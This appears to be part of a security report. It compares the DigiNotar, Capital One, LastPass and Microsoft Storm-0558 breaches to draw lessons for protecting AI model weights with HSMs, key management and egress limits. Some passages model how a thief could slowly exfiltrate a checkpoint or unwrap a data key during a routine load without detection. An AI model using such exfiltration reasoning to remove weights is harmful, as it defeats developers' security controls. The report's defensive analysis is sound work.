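An HSM-backed storage key would have helped LastPass somewhat. The intruder couldn't have assembled a copy of the key from a repository and a vault, and would have had to send requests to a KMS to use it. If the engineers had permission to decrypt, though, the KMS would have accepted requests made with the stolen credentials. The main gain would have been a log of each request and a key that LastPass could disable.

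### What stayed encrypted

The stolen LastPass backup contained a second layer of encryption. Each customer's device encrypts the passwords and notes in a vault with a key it derives from the customer's master password. LastPass never receives that password, so neither its engineers nor someone who had taken over an engineer's account could decrypt the vaults.

According to the ICO, the intruder obtained readable email addresses for 1,631,410 British users, because only the outer layer protected the addresses. The intruder also took vault data belonging to 1,216,107 British users. Their saved passwords remained encrypted, but the website addresses in the vaults had no inner layer, so the intruder could read them.

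The inner layer is only as strong as the customer's password, because a thief with the file can guess passwords offline for as long as they like. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that US agents had linked a cryptocurrency theft of about $150 million to the people behind the LastPass breach. LastPass replied that it had seen no definitive proof of a link, and the ICO found no evidence that the intruder had read any vault's encrypted contents. The developer's data key is a random 256-bit value, so a thief could not feasibly guess it.

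DigiNotar's card payment keys, Capital One's substitute values and the LastPass vaults all survived because, in each case, the identity the intruder had taken over couldn't use the relevant key.

A developer can't copy the LastPass design for a model in production, because the inference service needs the readable weights. But if only five of the developer's twenty checkpoints are in use, the developer could wrap the data keys for the other fifteen under a separate root key that no service has permission to use, and enable that root key only when someone needs one of those models. An intruder who took over every inference server could then get five models at most.

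### Microsoft lost the key itself

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government associates with China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. About 60,000 of the messages came from the State Department.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token that identifies the user and signs it with a secret key. The mail service accepted any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had a copy of a 2016 signing key, so it could make its own tokens without contacting Microsoft's signing system. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for company and government accounts too.

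The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The attackers used a consumer signing key that Microsoft had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing these keys that year after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

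Regular replacement does more for a signing key than for a root key, because services can stop accepting the old signing key.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 possibilities, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it. In September 2023, the company wrote that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. It later found no crash dump containing the key, but did not publish a correction until March 2024. Microsoft knows that the group had entered its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's compromised device, and believes without specific evidence that the two intrusions were connected.

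If the key did leak through a program's memory, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft. The group would have needed to control Microsoft's signing service each time it wanted a token, as DigiNotar's intruder controlled DigiNotar's. Of the four cases, this one best supports using HSMs.

The Board recommended keeping such keys in isolated systems, using HSMs where feasible. For workloads that traditional HSMs may not be able to handle, it advised "isolated key storage with minimal key release". Scale is a much smaller problem for model weights, since the developer's 2,000 servers need only 2,000 unwraps a day, while Microsoft signs tokens for more than a billion customers.

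In *Securing our future* (2024), Microsoft reported that it had begun generating, storing and replacing its token-signing keys in a managed HSM service. In *Securing our future* (2025), it reported that it had also moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines, a form of TEE, and was doing the same for business accounts. By November 2025, it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens.

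The second stage addresses the weakness that DigiNotar's intruder exploited. Once an HSM holds the key, the signing service becomes the obvious target. A TEE makes that service harder to take over from the host server.

### How long the misuse lasted

| Breach | Where the key was | What the intruder used | Did the intruder break an HSM? | First known misuse to first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
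| DigiNotar, 2011 | In an HSM | Servers allowed to request signatures | No sign of it | 9 days |
| Capital One, 2019 | Not disclosed | A server's role | No sign of it | 117 days |
| LastPass, 2022 | In a code repository, encrypted under a key in four vaults | An engineer's vault | No, the intruder copied the keys from elsewhere | 57 days |
| Microsoft, 2023 | In a signing system that did not yet use HSMs | A copy of the key | Unknown how the key leaked | 31 days |

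The figures for the last two breaches understate the delay. At LastPass, the first automatic alert about the second intrusion came on 15 October, 23 days after the copying ended. It went to an email list mostly of staff at a sister company, who were confused about who should respond, and the security team learned of it 18 days later. Microsoft traced the first mailbox access to 15 May 2023, but it normally kept logs for only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier. If the group took the key in 2021, it had it for about two years before anyone noticed.

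DigiNotar detected its intruder fastest, through a routine test that compared issued certificates with administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, they found certificates that nobody had ordered. The intruder still created another 124 the next day. DigiNotar believed it had contained the breach by the end of July, but the false Google certificate was not revoked until 29 August, after a Gmail user posted his browser's warning on a support forum.

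An outsider warned Capital One by email. LastPass got an alert when its intruder tried actions that the stolen account didn't normally perform. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the Microsoft breach before Microsoft did. It had written its own rule to search its mail logs for unusual access, and the rule raised an alert on 16 June, a day after the department's security team first saw something odd. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway.

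The State Department could write that rule only because it paid for a more expensive licence that included the log. British victims lacked the log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge.

It also recommended that identity systems record every token they issue and reject any that isn't in the record, as Google already did for many of its own. This check catches forgeries even when the signature is valid. It resembles DigiNotar's test and the comparison of a KMS log with server restarts.

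These delays are not unusual. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

A thief could copy the developer's 1 TB checkpoint in 14 days at 6.6 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, or in 122 days at less than 0.8 megabits a second. Under RAND's example cap of 400 KB an hour, the thief could remove about 134 MB in 14 days and 1.2 GB in 122. An egress limit therefore gives defenders more time to detect the theft, which these medians suggest they often need.

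Intruders also act quickly once they are in. One criminal group often breaks into a network and passes the access to another. SecurityWeek reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks automation explains many of the short intervals. A credential that expires after an hour would still be valid after such a quick handover.

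### How often intrusions begin with stolen credentials

The 2025 figures seem at first to weaken the identity view. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report. The latest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

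According to Security Point Break (2026), flaws accounted for 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse accounted for 13%, down from 22% according to the security company Descope. The fall is partly because Verizon's later edition counts pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate category.

Mandiant's figures are similar. Flaws began 32% of the intrusions it investigated, and SecurityWeek puts stolen credentials at 9%.

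Both sets of figures record how intruders first got in, not how they later reached protected data. The theft from LastPass began with a flaw in Plex, but the intruder needed the engineer's master password to read the backups. DigiNotar's intruder also entered through flawed software, then used an administrator's rights to send requests to the HSM. Both breaches could be classified as exploited flaws based on their first step, so the share of intrusions that begin with stolen credentials is a poor guide to how often intruders use credentials to read encrypted data.

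Verizon's chart also leaves out breaches caused by insiders who misuse their access, and such insiders would be among the people most likely to misuse a decryption permission.

The pattern is different in cloud systems, where many developers keep their weights. Fixed Intel reports that 23% of Mandiant's cloud cases began with voice phishing (deceiving someone by telephone), 16% with stolen credentials, 15% with email phishing, 14% with insiders and only 6% with exploited flaws. If these figures are right, more than half of the intrusions began with phishing or stolen credentials. Mandiant's clients are organisations that hired investigators, so they may not be typical.

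### What case reports leave out

Investigators can study only the breaches that someone noticed, so the true delays before detection are probably longer than the recorded ones. The LastPass intruder was noticed after trying something unusual, and the DigiNotar intruder after issuing certificates that matched no order. A thief who unwrapped one data key during a normal server start might have done neither.

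Important evidence was missing in at least three of the cases. DigiNotar's HSM logs were gone before Fox-IT arrived. Microsoft had no logs that showed how its key left. LastPass never learned how the intruder got into the developer's laptop, partly because the intruder covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time. The Board now advises cloud companies to keep records of access to such keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

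First accounts of a breach can also be wrong. On 15 September 2022, LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, announced that investigators had found no evidence that the August intrusion involved customer data. This was true of the first intrusion, but an intruder was copying customer backups when he made the announcement. Six months later, Toubba (2023) wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the thief had taken both an encrypted login database and its separately stored key.

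These four cases also can't show how often hardware fails compared with credentials. Nobody found signs of a broken HSM, but someone who extracted a key could use it elsewhere without leaving a trace in the device's log. Attacks that an HSM stopped are also missing, since companies have little reason to report failed thefts.

None of the four breaches involved model weights. Verizon and Mandiant count intrusions of every kind, so their figures can't settle whether anyone has obtained a frontier model's weights through an authorised unwrap. A checkpoint's size might make its theft easier to notice than the theft of a certificate or an email. But if the thief copied the file slowly, the developer's KMS log might show only one more routine load, and the developer might never learn of the theft. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that no such theft has happened.
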